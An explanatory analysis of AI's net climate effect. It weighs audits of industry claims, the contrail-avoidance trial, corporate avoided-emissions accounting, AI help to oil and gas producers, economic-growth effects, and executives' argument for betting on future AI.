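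He searched the internet for prominent publications that the media often repeated, and chose eight. Between September and October 2025, he collected every statement that AI would reduce emissions, including indirect claims, such as that it would make nuclear power cheaper. For each statement, he recorded the type of AI and the strongest evidence cited.

Of the 154 claims, 150 concerned what Joshi calls "traditional" AI and only four concerned consumer generative AI, such as general-purpose chatbots. All four came from a 2023 Microsoft paper. One was that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot helps developers write code up to 55% faster, which does not measure emissions. He found no example of a consumer chatbot producing a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions.

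| Strongest evidence cited | Share of claims | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 55 |
| Corporate website or report | 29% | 45 |
| Published academic paper | 26% | 40 |
| News media, institutions, campaign groups or unpublished papers | 8% | 12 |

Some of the references were very weak. For its statement that AI could avoid up to half of construction waste, the IEA cited the website of a cost-estimating company, which offered no primary evidence. Its figure for fuel savings at the cruise operator Carnival came from a site with no named authors. These examples suggest that the agency checked its sources poorly, but Joshi did not establish whether either number contributed to the 1,400 million tonnes.

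Google said that its Solar API, which maps roofs suitable for solar panels, had helped partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions in 2024, about 6,000 times what running the tool emitted. According to Joshi, the footnotes show that this figure covers all the emissions avoided by the panels, not just those avoided because of the tool. If the tool was responsible for 1% of the installations, its share would be 60,000 tonnes. That would still be 60 times its own emissions, so the tool may well help the climate, but by far less than 6 million tonnes.

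### How reliable is the audit?

Six environmental and digital-rights groups, including Beyond Fossil Fuels, Friends of the Earth US and Stand.earth, commissioned and published the audit. They had an interest in the result because they campaign against fossil-fuelled data centres. But Joshi published the full list of claims he assessed, so others can check how he classified them.

Joshi's sample of eight sources was small and uneven. Four came from Microsoft or one of its executives, one came from Google, two were chapters of the same IEA report, and one was Stern's paper. None came from Amazon, Meta or OpenAI. His percentages therefore describe these influential documents rather than the whole industry. Joshi left out *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning*, a large 2019 academic survey of climate uses, because it does not claim that AI brings a net benefit. That follows his rules,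 but including the survey might well have raised the share of claims with academic support.

Some coding choices also favoured his conclusion. He classed 17 claims as traditional AI although the type was unclear, and did the same with "narrow" generative systems, such as a chatbot trained only on climate science reports. Leaving out the 17 claims hardly changes the result, since 133 of the remaining 137 would still be traditional. Even if all 17 had involved consumer chatbots, which Joshi rules out, generative AI would account for only 14% of the claims. His treatment of narrow systems could matter more, because a specialised chatbot may run on the same kind of large model as a general one.

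A claim without an academic citation may still be true, since a factory can measure its fuel use accurately without publishing a paper. An academic paper, in turn, may contain only a simulation. But when the evidence is missing, outsiders cannot check the claim. The campaign's press release, CAAD's *Big Tech's AI Climate Hoax*, called 74% of the claims "unproven", which is too strong because this group includes every claim that cited a company, a government body or a news report. Joshi himself notes that many examples involve real, measured reductions.

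He also counted every claim equally, whether the claimed saving was a thousand tonnes or a billion, and he did not test the models behind the IEA's and Stern's totals. His conclusion that a net benefit "lacks any credible basis" is therefore stronger than his data justify. The audit shows that the published support is often poor, but not that the savings are smaller than the emissions.

His distinction between types of AI holds up better. He cites scenarios from the equipment maker Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. Traditional AI would account for about 7% to 14% of their combined use. If most of the savings come from that small share, this strengthens the climate case for traditional AI and weakens the case for expanding chatbots. David Rolnick, a computer scientist who led the 2019 survey, said, "We can have the former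 without the latter."

The two types of AI overlap, since they can share chips and data centres, and a coding agent can help an engineer build a predictive model for a power grid. To claim a share of the savings for generative AI, a company would need to show that the engineer could not have built the model as well or as soon without the agent. None of the claims in the audit included such evidence.

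When the Guardian asked the organisations to respond, Google defended its estimates, Microsoft declined to comment and the IEA did not reply, according to e-mc2.gr's *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*, a repost of the newspaper's story. IEA analysts had earlier written in RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication, that fears that AI would greatly worsen climate change were overstated, as were hopes that AI alone would solve it.

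## What has AI been shown to cut, and what does it add elsewhere?

In a randomised trial in 2025, predictive AI cut contrails by about 60% on flights that followed its suggested routes, but few flights did. Controlled evidence for traffic lights, buildings and power grids is thinner, and the measured savings are tiny compared with the industry's emissions. AI also helps oil and gas companies produce more fuel, which could add 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, according to a 2026 modelling study. Nobody has yet combined all of AI's effects into one account.

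### Steering aircraft around contrails

Contrails are clouds that form when water vapour condenses on soot from aircraft engines. In cold, humid air they can last for hours and trap heat, especially at night. A small minority of flights cause most of this warming, so airlines could avoid much of it by changing the height or route of those flights.

Sankar, Dean and colleagues tested contrail avoidance on American Airlines flights from the United States to Europe between January and May 2025 (*Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance*, 2026). Their machine-learning model uses weather forecasts to predict where contrails will form. Every two or three weeks, they randomly assigned each route to a treatment or control group. They counted only flights whose forecast contrails would cause at least as much warming as 10 tonnes of CO2.

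For treatment flights, the airline's planning software offered dispatchers an optional extra plan that avoided contrails. After the trial, an automated system matched contrails in satellite images to individual flights. The table compares the treatment flights with 1,172 control flights.

| Treatment flights | Number | Reduction in contrails | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,232 | 11.6% | 2–20% |
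| Dispatcher chose the avoidance plan | 190 | 29.5% | 10–46% |
| Crew also flew it as planned | 112 | 62.0% | 47–75% |

Only the 11.6% figure compares the full randomised groups, but it probably overstates what the system achieved. About 15% of treatment flights had an avoidance plan, so a 30% reduction on those flights would lower the whole group's contrails by only about 5%. The rest of the difference probably came from chance or differences between the routes.

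The 62% figure may also be too high, because dispatchers tended to ignore the avoidance plans when they were busy, for example in bad weather. When the researchers compared the 112 flights with ordinary plans for the same flights, the forecast reduction was 49%. PYMNTS's *Google and American Airlines Use AI to Reduce Contrails 62%* attributes the 62% to a trial of 2,400 flights without explaining that it applies to only 112 of them.

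The 112 flights used almost exactly as much fuel per kilometre as the control flights, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference of about 1%. Google calculates that avoiding contrails across American Airlines' whole fleet would raise fuel use by 0.3% and prevent 20 times as much warming as the extra fuel would cause.

The trial's benefit to the climate was small. If each of the 112 flights covered 3,000 to 5,000 km within the area the satellite monitored, together they avoided warming equivalent to very roughly 600 to 1,100 tonnes of CO2. The benefit comes from fewer heat-trapping clouds, not from the aircraft emitting less CO2.

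Staff from Google, American Airlines, the flight-planning company Flightkeys and the research group Contrails.org ran the trial and measured its results. They had an interest in its success, but they defined the groups before seeing the satellite data. The satellite misses some contrails, so the total reduction may be smaller than the measured one.

Airlines are still testing the method. More than 80 Cathay Pacific flights have followed routes meant to avoid contrails in a newer trial, according to Google's *Our new contrail avoidance trial in Asia-Pacific*. *Operation Blue Skies* describes plans to involve air traffic managers in trials across a whole airspace.

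### Traffic lights, buildings and power grids

Google's Green Light analyses driving patterns from Google Maps and recommends new timings for traffic signals. Google says it can reduce stops by up to 30% and emissions at junctions by up to 10%. These are upper limits rather than averages, and Google estimates the emissions from traffic data instead of measuring exhaust. A 10% cut at some junctions is much less than 10% of a city's traffic emissions.

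A 2012 test in Pittsburgh had a clearer comparison. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University installed signals that adjusted to traffic at nine junctions and compared drives on the same routes under the old and new systems. Travel times fell by about 25% and estimated emissions by about 20%. The test was too small to show whether smoother traffic would encourage people to drive more.

The best-known result for buildings is Google's 2016 announcement that DeepMind's machine learning had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by 40%. At an efficient site, where cooling uses about 7% of the electricity, the same cut would save less than 3% of the total.

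DeepMind later worked with the equipment maker Trane to test a similar system in two commercial buildings. The system used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. It used 9% less cooling energy than the existing controls in one building and 13% less in the other, according to results published in 2022. The companies that built the system also measured the savings, and two sites are too few to establish a typical result.

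In a randomised trial, the economists Alec Brandon, Christopher Clapp, John List, Robert Metcalfe and Michael Price studied 1,385 Californian households, some of which received smart thermostats. Over 18 months the thermostats had no significant effect on energy use, partly because people overrode the efficient settings. The devices were simpler than today's, but the result shows why engineers' estimates can fail in people's homes.

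On power grids, the usual measured result is a more accurate forecast. Open Climate Fix, a British non-profit, supplies machine-learning forecasts of solar output to Great Britain's grid operator. With more accurate forecasts, operators can keep fewer gas plants running in reserve. Avoiding 100 MW of gas generation for 2,000 hours, for example, would save about 76,000 tonnes of CO2 at 380 grams per kilowatt-hour. To measure the actual saving, researchers would need to know which plants the operator would have used with the old forecast.

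All these systems are predictive AI or ordinary optimisation software, not chatbots.

### How companies count the emissions they avoid

Technology companies report much larger savings than these trials have measured. Google said in its 2025 environmental report that five products had helped others avoid 26 million tonnes of emissions in 2024. That is more than the 18.8 million tonnes Google reported for its own footprint in 2025. The products were Nest thermostats, the Solar API, fuel-efficient routes in Google Maps, Green Light and the mapping program Google Earth Pro.

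Like the emissions avoided by clean-power purchases, these savings are estimates. A simplified formula is:

**avoided emissions = (emissions without the product − emissions with it) × the product's share of the credit**

The first term is the baseline, which for Google Maps is the fuel that the fastest route would have needed. Google compares this with the fuel needed for the fuel-efficient route the driver chose. The comparison overstates the saving if some drivers would have taken the efficient route anyway.

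Suppose drivers make a billion trips with such a tool. The fastest route causes 2.0 kg of CO2 and the efficient route 1.9 kg.

| Assumption | Emissions avoided (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Every driver would have taken the fastest route | 100,000 |
| 40% would have taken the efficient route anyway | 60,000 |
| In addition, cheaper trips lead to 2% more driving | 22,000 |

The same trips produce a saving almost five times as large under the first assumption as under the last.

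Several companies can also claim the same saving. If a roof's solar panels avoid 50 tonnes of emissions over their lifetime, the panel maker, the installer, the bank that financed them and the company that mapped the roof may each report 50 tonnes. Their claims add up to 200 tonnes, although the panels avoided only 50. The companies could divide the credit, but they have no agreed way to do so.

Google's total also leaves out products that may raise emissions. A company that takes credit for the emissions avoided when a driver takes a shorter route should also count the emissions from the extra oil a customer produces with its software. Holly Alpine, a former Microsoft manager, calls such added emissions "enabled emissions".

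### AI contracts with oil and gas companies

Oil companies use AI to interpret seismic surveys, choose where to drill and recover more from existing fields. Processing a 3D seismic survey used to take a year and now takes about two weeks, according to a Boston Consulting Group presentation cited in Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*. The Norwegian company Equinor attributed 27 discoveries to AI and new seismic technology. Devon Energy reported a 25% improvement in production after adopting machine learning, according to *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren't Being Counted* (Scotten, 2026).

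Technology companies also build tools for oil companies. *AI's climate problem is worse than we thought* (Atkin, 2026) describes a 2019 partnership that Microsoft and ExxonMobil said could raise Exxon's output by up to 50,000 barrels a day. At about 0.43 tonnes of CO2 per barrel, burning the extra oil would emit nearly 8 million tonnes a year, almost 40% of Microsoft's reported footprint. If half of that oil replaced oil from other producers, the net increase would be about 4 million tonnes a year.

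Some estimates leave out this replacement. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that AI could help companies extract another 470 billion to 1,000 billion barrels from existing fields by 2050. *Counting own goals* (2026) converts this into 7.8 to 16.6 billion tonnes of extra emissions a year by assuming that people would burn all of it in addition to other oil. The world currently uses fewer than 40 billion barrels a year, so consumption would have to rise by roughly 50% to 100%. Much of the extra oil would more plausibly replace oil from new fields. The paper acknowledges that its examples do not establish a general causal link between digital technology and fossil fuel production.

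### The Alpine study

In August 2026 *npj Climate Action* published a study that does allow for replacement. Will and Holly Alpine wrote it with the Purdue University economist Maksym Chepeliev and the independent researcher Nathan Geldner. The Alpines, who are married, left Microsoft in 2024 and founded the Enabled Emissions Campaign, which seeks to hold technology companies accountable for helping expand fossil fuel production.

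The researchers used a computable general equilibrium model, which represents the world economy as industries and households that respond to prices. If AI lets a company produce oil with less labour and equipment, oil becomes cheaper and buyers use more of it. The model then adjusts every other market until supply matches demand.

The team used data and forecasts about AI to estimate productivity gains for fossil fuels and renewables, and aligned the results with the IEA's projections for 2035. Chandrashekar (2026) explains in *AI Productivity Gains Could Raise Emissions Across Energy-Intensive Manufacturing* that the team also included electricity transmission, shipping and energy-intensive industry. The 64 scenarios ranged from no AI use to heavy use.

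When AI raised productivity in both fossil fuels and renewables, emissions increased by 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, or 1.2% to 4.8% of the energy sector's 2024 total. Renewables would need productivity gains four to five times as large as those in fossil fuels to keep emissions from rising.

Fossil fuels have the larger effect mainly because they supply more of the world's energy. If they supply 80 units and renewables supply 15, a 1% increase in fossil output adds 0.8 units. Renewables would have to grow by more than 5% to add as much.

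News reports often put the increase at 3 to 13 times data centres' current emissions. Common Dreams reports that this range applies when the model includes only fossil fuel gains. The net increase of 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes is about 3 to 10 times the IEA's implied figure of 175 million tonnes for data centres in 2025.

### How much weight the study can bear

The direction of the result is plausible, because cheaper fossil fuels usually lead people to burn more of them. The size is much less certain because it depends on the assumed productivity gains, and some published forecasts of those gains are very optimistic. For example, Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could cut the cost of drilling new US wells by about 30% and expand recoverable US oil by 8% to 20%, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. Like the estimates of AI's potential savings, the study describes what could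 happen if AI were widely adopted.

Holly Alpine told Axios in *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) that emissions fell only in scenarios where AI brought no productivity gains to fossil fuels. This finding partly reflects the researchers' choice of scenarios. Their break-even figure implies that emissions would also fall if productivity gains for renewables were more than five times those for fossil fuels, so they apparently did not test a difference that large.

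The model omits breakthroughs in technologies such as fusion and long-duration storage, so its result could be too pessimistic. It also omits barriers such as slow permits, which could keep gains in renewables from being put to use. The uses it covers do not include savings in buildings and road transport, which are central to the IEA's estimate.

The Alpines' campaign has an interest in a high figure. But Chepeliev works on the underlying model professionally, and the study passed peer review. Economists without a link to the campaign or the companies could usefully test the result next by running the model with productivity gains measured at oil fields.

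### The companies' case for the contracts

Microsoft told Inside Climate News that technology has a critical role in cutting emissions across industry, and that progress must balance "today's energy needs" with future innovation. The American Petroleum Institute, the main US oil trade group, told Axios that its industry is producing more energy while reducing emissions.

AI can detect methane leaks and make gas-fired power plants more efficient, as the Alpine study acknowledges. But when oil companies claim that AI cuts emissions, they usually count only those from their own operations, while most of the CO2 comes from customers burning the fuel. A company can halve its leaks and still cause higher total emissions by selling more oil.

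Another defence is that a rival would supply the software if one company refused. This is probably true of general cloud computing, which many firms sell. The argument is less convincing for custom tools that need specialist engineers, because a refusal by several large providers could raise costs and delay projects.

In 2020, Google said it would stop building custom AI tools for oil and gas extraction. Microsoft adopted a weaker policy in 2022, limiting specialised help with extraction to energy companies that had committed to net-zero emissions. The policy still allows customers to expand production, even if their net-zero targets are decades away.

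AI developers are now also starting to sell to oil and gas producers. OpenAI and the technology group G42 have agreed to deploy AI agents at Adnoc, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, according to an article listed in Roberts's *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse* (2026). The research firm Rystad Energy expects AI and other digital technology to create nearly $500 billion in value for oil and gas producers between 2026 and 2030, so suppliers have a strong reason to stay in the market.

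Brian Janous, who worked with Holly Alpine at Microsoft and now runs a data-centre developer, argues that clean technology will win anyway and that people should focus on using AI to speed it up. Clean technology may well win eventually, but extra oil and gas burned before then would still add to warming.

### More growth, more energy

AI could also raise emissions by making the whole economy larger. The IEA estimates that this growth could add 1% to 4% to world energy demand in 2035, depending on how widely people use AI. It based the estimate on work with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on how AI might raise productivity task by task.

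The IEA expects the economic gains from AI to be concentrated in rich countries and in services such as finance and software, both of which use relatively little energy per dollar of output. Energy demand would therefore rise by a smaller percentage than economic output. If AI raised world output by 4% and each 1% of growth increased energy demand by 0.5%, demand would rise by 2%.

At the carbon intensity of the 2024 energy mix, a 1% to 4% increase in energy demand would cause roughly 350 million to 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. Even the low end matches the IEA's central projection for emissions from all data centres in 2035. The agency says energy policy and technology will affect demand much more than AI-driven growth will.

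A study of the US economy found a far smaller effect, an increase of about 897,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. It combined estimates of how much AI could raise productivity in each industry with existing data on energy use and emissions (The Brighter Side of News, *AI has a minimal effect on greenhouse gas emissions*). The increase equals about 0.06% of what the US power sector emitted in 2025.

Much faster growth would have a larger effect. MIT Sloan reports that if AI eventually raised world output by 25%, the En-ROADS climate model would project warming of 3.6°C in 2100 instead of 3.3°C. The estimates differ mainly because nobody knows how much AI will raise output. Faster growth would also make people richer, so higher emissions are only part of its effect on their welfare.

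### What a full account would need

A complete account would compare the world with AI to the same world without it, and would include:

- emissions from running data centres and making their hardware
- measured savings, multiplied by the number of people and companies that actually use each tool
- extra fossil fuel production, minus the production it replaces
- the effects of faster growth and of rebound
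- a rule that counts each tonne only once

The published estimates can't be added reliably because some effects would be counted twice. Faster growth and cheaper fuel both raise demand for the same oil and gas, and the Alpine study has already subtracted some savings. As a rough illustration, data centres (350 million tonnes), faster growth (350 million to 1.4 billion) and the Alpine study's net increase (470 million to 1.8 billion) total about 1.2 to 3.6 billion tonnes a year. The IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes of potential savings would exceed the low end of that range but not the high end. At half the assumed adoption, the savings would fall short of even the low end.

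Sterman and Turliuk (2026), of MIT, argue that without climate policy, rebound effects are likely to erode or reverse the savings from AI. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) is one of the broadest attempts so far to estimate AI's net effect. It adds AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate, and includes both faster growth and the life-cycle emissions of AI infrastructure. In this model, if AI transformed the economy as the Industrial Revolution did, annual emissions would almost double to 111 billion tonnes by 2100, and warming would reach 4.2°C.

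That scenario assumes very weak climate policy, with an average carbon price of $6 a tonne in 2020 that rises by 2.5% a year to only about $43 by 2100. The model is also deliberately simple. It can show how growth and policy interact over a century, but not whether a particular use of AI, such as rerouting aircraft or controlling a building's cooling, saves as much as its developer reports.

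## Is it reasonable to accept higher emissions now because more capable AI may solve the problem later?

The argument is partly reasonable, because AI is speeding up some kinds of research and even a modest cut in emissions later could outweigh a limited increase now. But insisting on cleaner power would probably delay AI rather than prevent it. Avoiding a delay of a year or two would justify the extra emissions only if AI went on to cut world emissions by a billion tonnes a year or more.

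### What the heads of AI companies have said

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made the argument bluntly in 2024, saying that the world is "not going to hit the climate goals anyway" and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Marcus, a scientist who often criticises the industry, quotes these remarks in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* and notes that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI.

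OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" that triumphs such as "fixing the climate" would eventually become commonplace with enough intelligence and abundant energy. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, read the essay mainly as a request for governments to help provide chips and power. In February 2026 Altman called concern about AI's electricity use "fair" and said the world needed to move very quickly to nuclear, wind or solar power, according to Fortune (2026).

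Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AI's energy use would be "very small" compared with the savings it makes possible, UKTN (2025) reported. In a February 2026 interview with Fortune (2026), he predicted a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years, with new materials for fusion or solar power.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the New York Times in September 2026 that the world would use "a lot more fossil fuel" in four or five years. He advised people who want a sustainable future to "lean into AI", as Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) recounts. That month the investor Andrew Beebe made a similar case to the clean-energy industry in Heatmap News' *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026), though he acknowledged that the carbon emissions are a serious problem.

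Only Schmidt explicitly prefers the bet to limits on AI. Altman and Hassabis predict that AI will help the climate, and a person can agree with them and still want data centres to run on clean power. Schmidt's conclusion needs four premises:

1. More capable AI will speed up research.
2. The research will produce cheaper clean technology.
3. People will deploy that technology soon enough to matter.
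4. Limiting AI's energy use or emissions now would delay all of this.

### Can AI speed up the research?

The first premise has become much stronger since Schmidt spoke. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. Marcus's objection that chatbots could not reliably solve river-crossing puzzles is now out of date.

He also argued that specialised systems, rather than energy-hungry chatbots, were the kind of AI that might help the climate. That still fairly describes most existing climate uses of AI, but it is a weaker objection to the argument about future research, because general-purpose models can now do advanced mathematics and write scientific software. According to Fortune (2025), DeepMind planned to open an automated laboratory in the United Kingdom in 2026 to search for superconductors and other materials, and to build its Gemini models into the whole facility.

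Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, however, because a computer can check a finished proof without building anything. Suppose engineers want a grid battery to survive one charge a day for 15 years, or about 5,500 charges. If they test it at four charges a day, the full test takes almost four years, no matter how quickly an AI system designed the battery.

AI can shorten some of this work too. In 2019 Kristen Severson and colleagues trained a model on 124 lithium-ion cells to predict a cell's lifespan using data from its first 100 charges. The average error was about 9%. Such predictions are less reliable for a new chemistry, which may fail in ways missing from the training data.

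AI has already contributed to several clean technologies, at different stages of development:

- **Materials.** In 2023 DeepMind's GNoME system predicted about 380,000 stable crystals. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the results the following year and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.
- **Batteries.** In 2024 Microsoft and a US government laboratory used AI to screen 32 million candidates for a battery material that could use up to 70% less lithium. They built a working prototype.
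- **Fusion.** In 2022 DeepMind and a Swiss research centre used AI to control superheated gas in an experimental reactor, which did not generate power.
- **Geothermal power.** In December 2025 the US start-up Zanskar announced that its models had led it to a hidden geothermal reservoir in Nevada, which it confirmed by drilling.

The geothermal discovery is the most useful of these as evidence because the company tested the prediction in the ground. The others show that AI can control experiments and search through candidates faster than people, but a candidate does not cut emissions until somebody can manufacture it at a competitive price.

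Investors expect more such results. Venture capital for AI in industrial innovation almost doubled in 2025, according to the IEA. Ulrich Speidel, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, argues in IT Brief's *AI could drive advances that solve the problems it brings, computer scientist suggests* (2026) that AI could offset its own energy needs by helping to improve solar panels, batteries and chips. More efficient chips would save less energy if companies responded by running more of them.

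### From discovery to deployment

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he expects advanced AI to improve clean energy, carbon removal and lab-grown meat, and to make cutting emissions "far less costly and disruptive". But he also lists limits that greater intelligence cannot quickly overcome, including the time experiments take, missing data, the laws of physics, and people's laws and habits.

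Suppose a new technology normally needs 10 years of research, 5 years of testing and 15 years for companies to build factories and win customers. Even if AI makes the research ten times faster, the whole process still takes 21 years instead of 30. If AI also halves the testing time, it takes 18.5 years. A technology that AI helped to discover in 2030 might then do little to reduce emissions before the 2040s.

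Many of the technologies needed to cut emissions already exist. Bell Labs demonstrated the first practical solar cell in 1954, and solar power supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024. High prices held solar back for most of that time, but developers today often wait for permits, grid connections or finance. Amodei himself says that regulation and misplaced fears have kept nuclear power, which works, from having much of the effect it could have had.

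Lower prices can overcome some political resistance. Pakistan imported about 17 GW of solar panels in 2024, largely because households and businesses wanted to avoid expensive grid electricity. If AI made batteries or geothermal power much cheaper, people would buy more of them even in countries with weak climate policies.

This works less well for technologies that have no customers without government support. Jacobin notes that many climate scenarios assume carbon removal will grow a thousandfold within a few decades, although it isn't profitable. Removing 2 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air would cost $200 billion even at $100 a tonne, which is far below the current price of removing it by machine. AI might help lower the price, but governments or companies would still have to agree to pay it.

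Relying on an unknown future technology has a precedent. In 2013 the economist William Nordhaus included in his DICE climate model a "backstop technology" that could replace all fossil fuels at a certain price. Such an assumption helps economists compare policies, but engineers cannot use it to work out what to build or when the technology will be ready.

### Could AI shorten the delays as well?

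AI might also reduce the delays in permitting and grid connection. It can draft environmental assessments, check applications for missing information and help engineers study how a new power plant would affect the grid. These tasks are mostly paperwork and calculation, which current models do well.

The clearest opportunity is in existing power lines. Operators usually limit a line's load based on cautious assumptions about the weather, because a hot cable sags. With sensors and better forecasts, they can let the line carry more power when wind cools it. The IEA estimated in 2025 that such tools could free up as much as 175 GW of transmission capacity worldwide without new lines. Operators could use that capacity to connect wind and solar farms, but also data centres.

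AI cannot shorten a public consultation whose length is set by law, or settle a dispute over who should pay for a power line. Opponents of a project can use it to write objections as easily as developers can use it to write applications. Governments have also been slow to encourage useful ways of using AI, and policies that promote it in the energy sector cover less than half of the world's energy demand, according to the IEA. The reply therefore supports the argument where delays are engineering or administrative, but much less where they are political.

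### A break-even calculation

CO2 builds up in the atmosphere, so cutting yearly emissions later does not by itself remove the CO2 already emitted. Fortunat Joos and colleagues compared climate models in 2013 and found that about 40% of a pulse of CO2 was still in the air after 100 years, and about a quarter after 1,000 years. Each extra tonne adds about the same amount of warming even if the world misses its climate goals, as Schmidt says it will.

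If running AI on fossil fuels instead of clean power added 200 million tonnes of CO2 a year, slightly more than all data centres emitted in 2025, the total over ten years would be 2 billion tonnes. That is about three weeks of the world's emissions from burning fuel. It would warm the planet by about 0.001°C, based on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate of 0.45°C per trillion tonnes.

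To break even, AI must later avoid at least as much as it added:

**yearly cut needed = extra emissions ÷ (years of savings gained × chance of success)**

The number of years of savings gained depends on what would have happened without the extra emissions. All the later savings count if AI's climate benefits would otherwise never have arrived, but only one year of savings counts if they would have arrived a year later. The table compares 20 years of savings with a delay of one or two years.

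| Chance of success | Limits would prevent 20 years of savings (million tonnes a year) | Limits would delay savings by two years (million tonnes a year) | Limits would delay savings by one year (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 200 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 25% | 400 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

In the first case the bet looks attractive. Even with a 10% chance of success, AI would need to cut emissions by only 1 billion tonnes a year, about 3% of what the world now emits from burning fuel. With a one-year delay, it would need to cut them by 4 billion tonnes a year, or 11%, if the chance of success were 50%, and by more than half if the chance were 10%.

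The calculation favors the bet in some ways. It omits the warming before the savings arrive and any help AI gives to oil and gas producers. The new gas plants could also run for longer than ten years. But the calculation also omits AI's benefits to medicine and other fields, which might justify some emissions even if the climate savings never came.

Nobody can measure the chance that more capable AI will solve the climate problem, and the heads of AI companies have not published an estimate. Any estimate should count only the savings that depend on more capable AI. This excludes better traffic signals and building controls, which existing software can already provide.

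### Would cleaner power slow AI down?

The case for a delay is strongest for sites that would have to wait for a grid connection if they had no onsite gas plants. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of these plants by 2030. At 60% of full output, they would supply about 8% to 15% of data centres' electricity that year.

If developers built none of the gas plants and found no other power for those sites, data centres would reach the same electricity use roughly 8 to 14 months later, at the growth rate the IEA expects. The delay could be one to two years if AI computing absorbed the whole loss. Progress in AI would probably be delayed less, because researchers would still improve their software and companies could prioritise their most valuable work.

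Developers would also find some power from other sources. In 2025 Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that US grids could take on 76 GW of new demand without new power plants if the new customers cut their electricity use by 0.25% over the year, at times when the grid was short of power. Data centres could then open sooner, without new gas plants that might run for decades, though existing gas and coal plants would supply much of the extra electricity at first.

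Money is a smaller obstacle to cleaner power than time. Beebe cites a McKinsey estimate that companies will spend $7 trillion on data centres by 2030, including 15% to 20% on power. If cleaner power cost 30% more, the total bill would rise by only about 5% to 6%. The companies could also afford to pay for the harm their emissions cause. In 2023 the EPA valued the damage from a tonne of CO2 at $190, so 200 million tonnes a year would cause $38 billion of damage. That is about 5% of the $745 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend in 2026.

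Buying clean power could even bring forward the benefits Schmidt hopes for. The IEA found that the share prices of some nuclear companies and energy start-ups have become more closely linked to AI, which suggests that investors expect data centres to buy their products. Early orders help such companies build their first plants and lower their costs, whereas a developer that chooses gas supports turbine makers.

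A company may still fear falling behind if it waits for clean power while its rivals burn gas. Jacobin argues that competition may prevent even well-meaning AI companies from slowing down. This is a good reason to require clean power from every developer in a country, although foreign rivals could still gain an advantage. Marcus wants independent scientists to assess the odds and the public to have a say, because the companies would get most of the profits from the bet while everyone would be affected by the warming.
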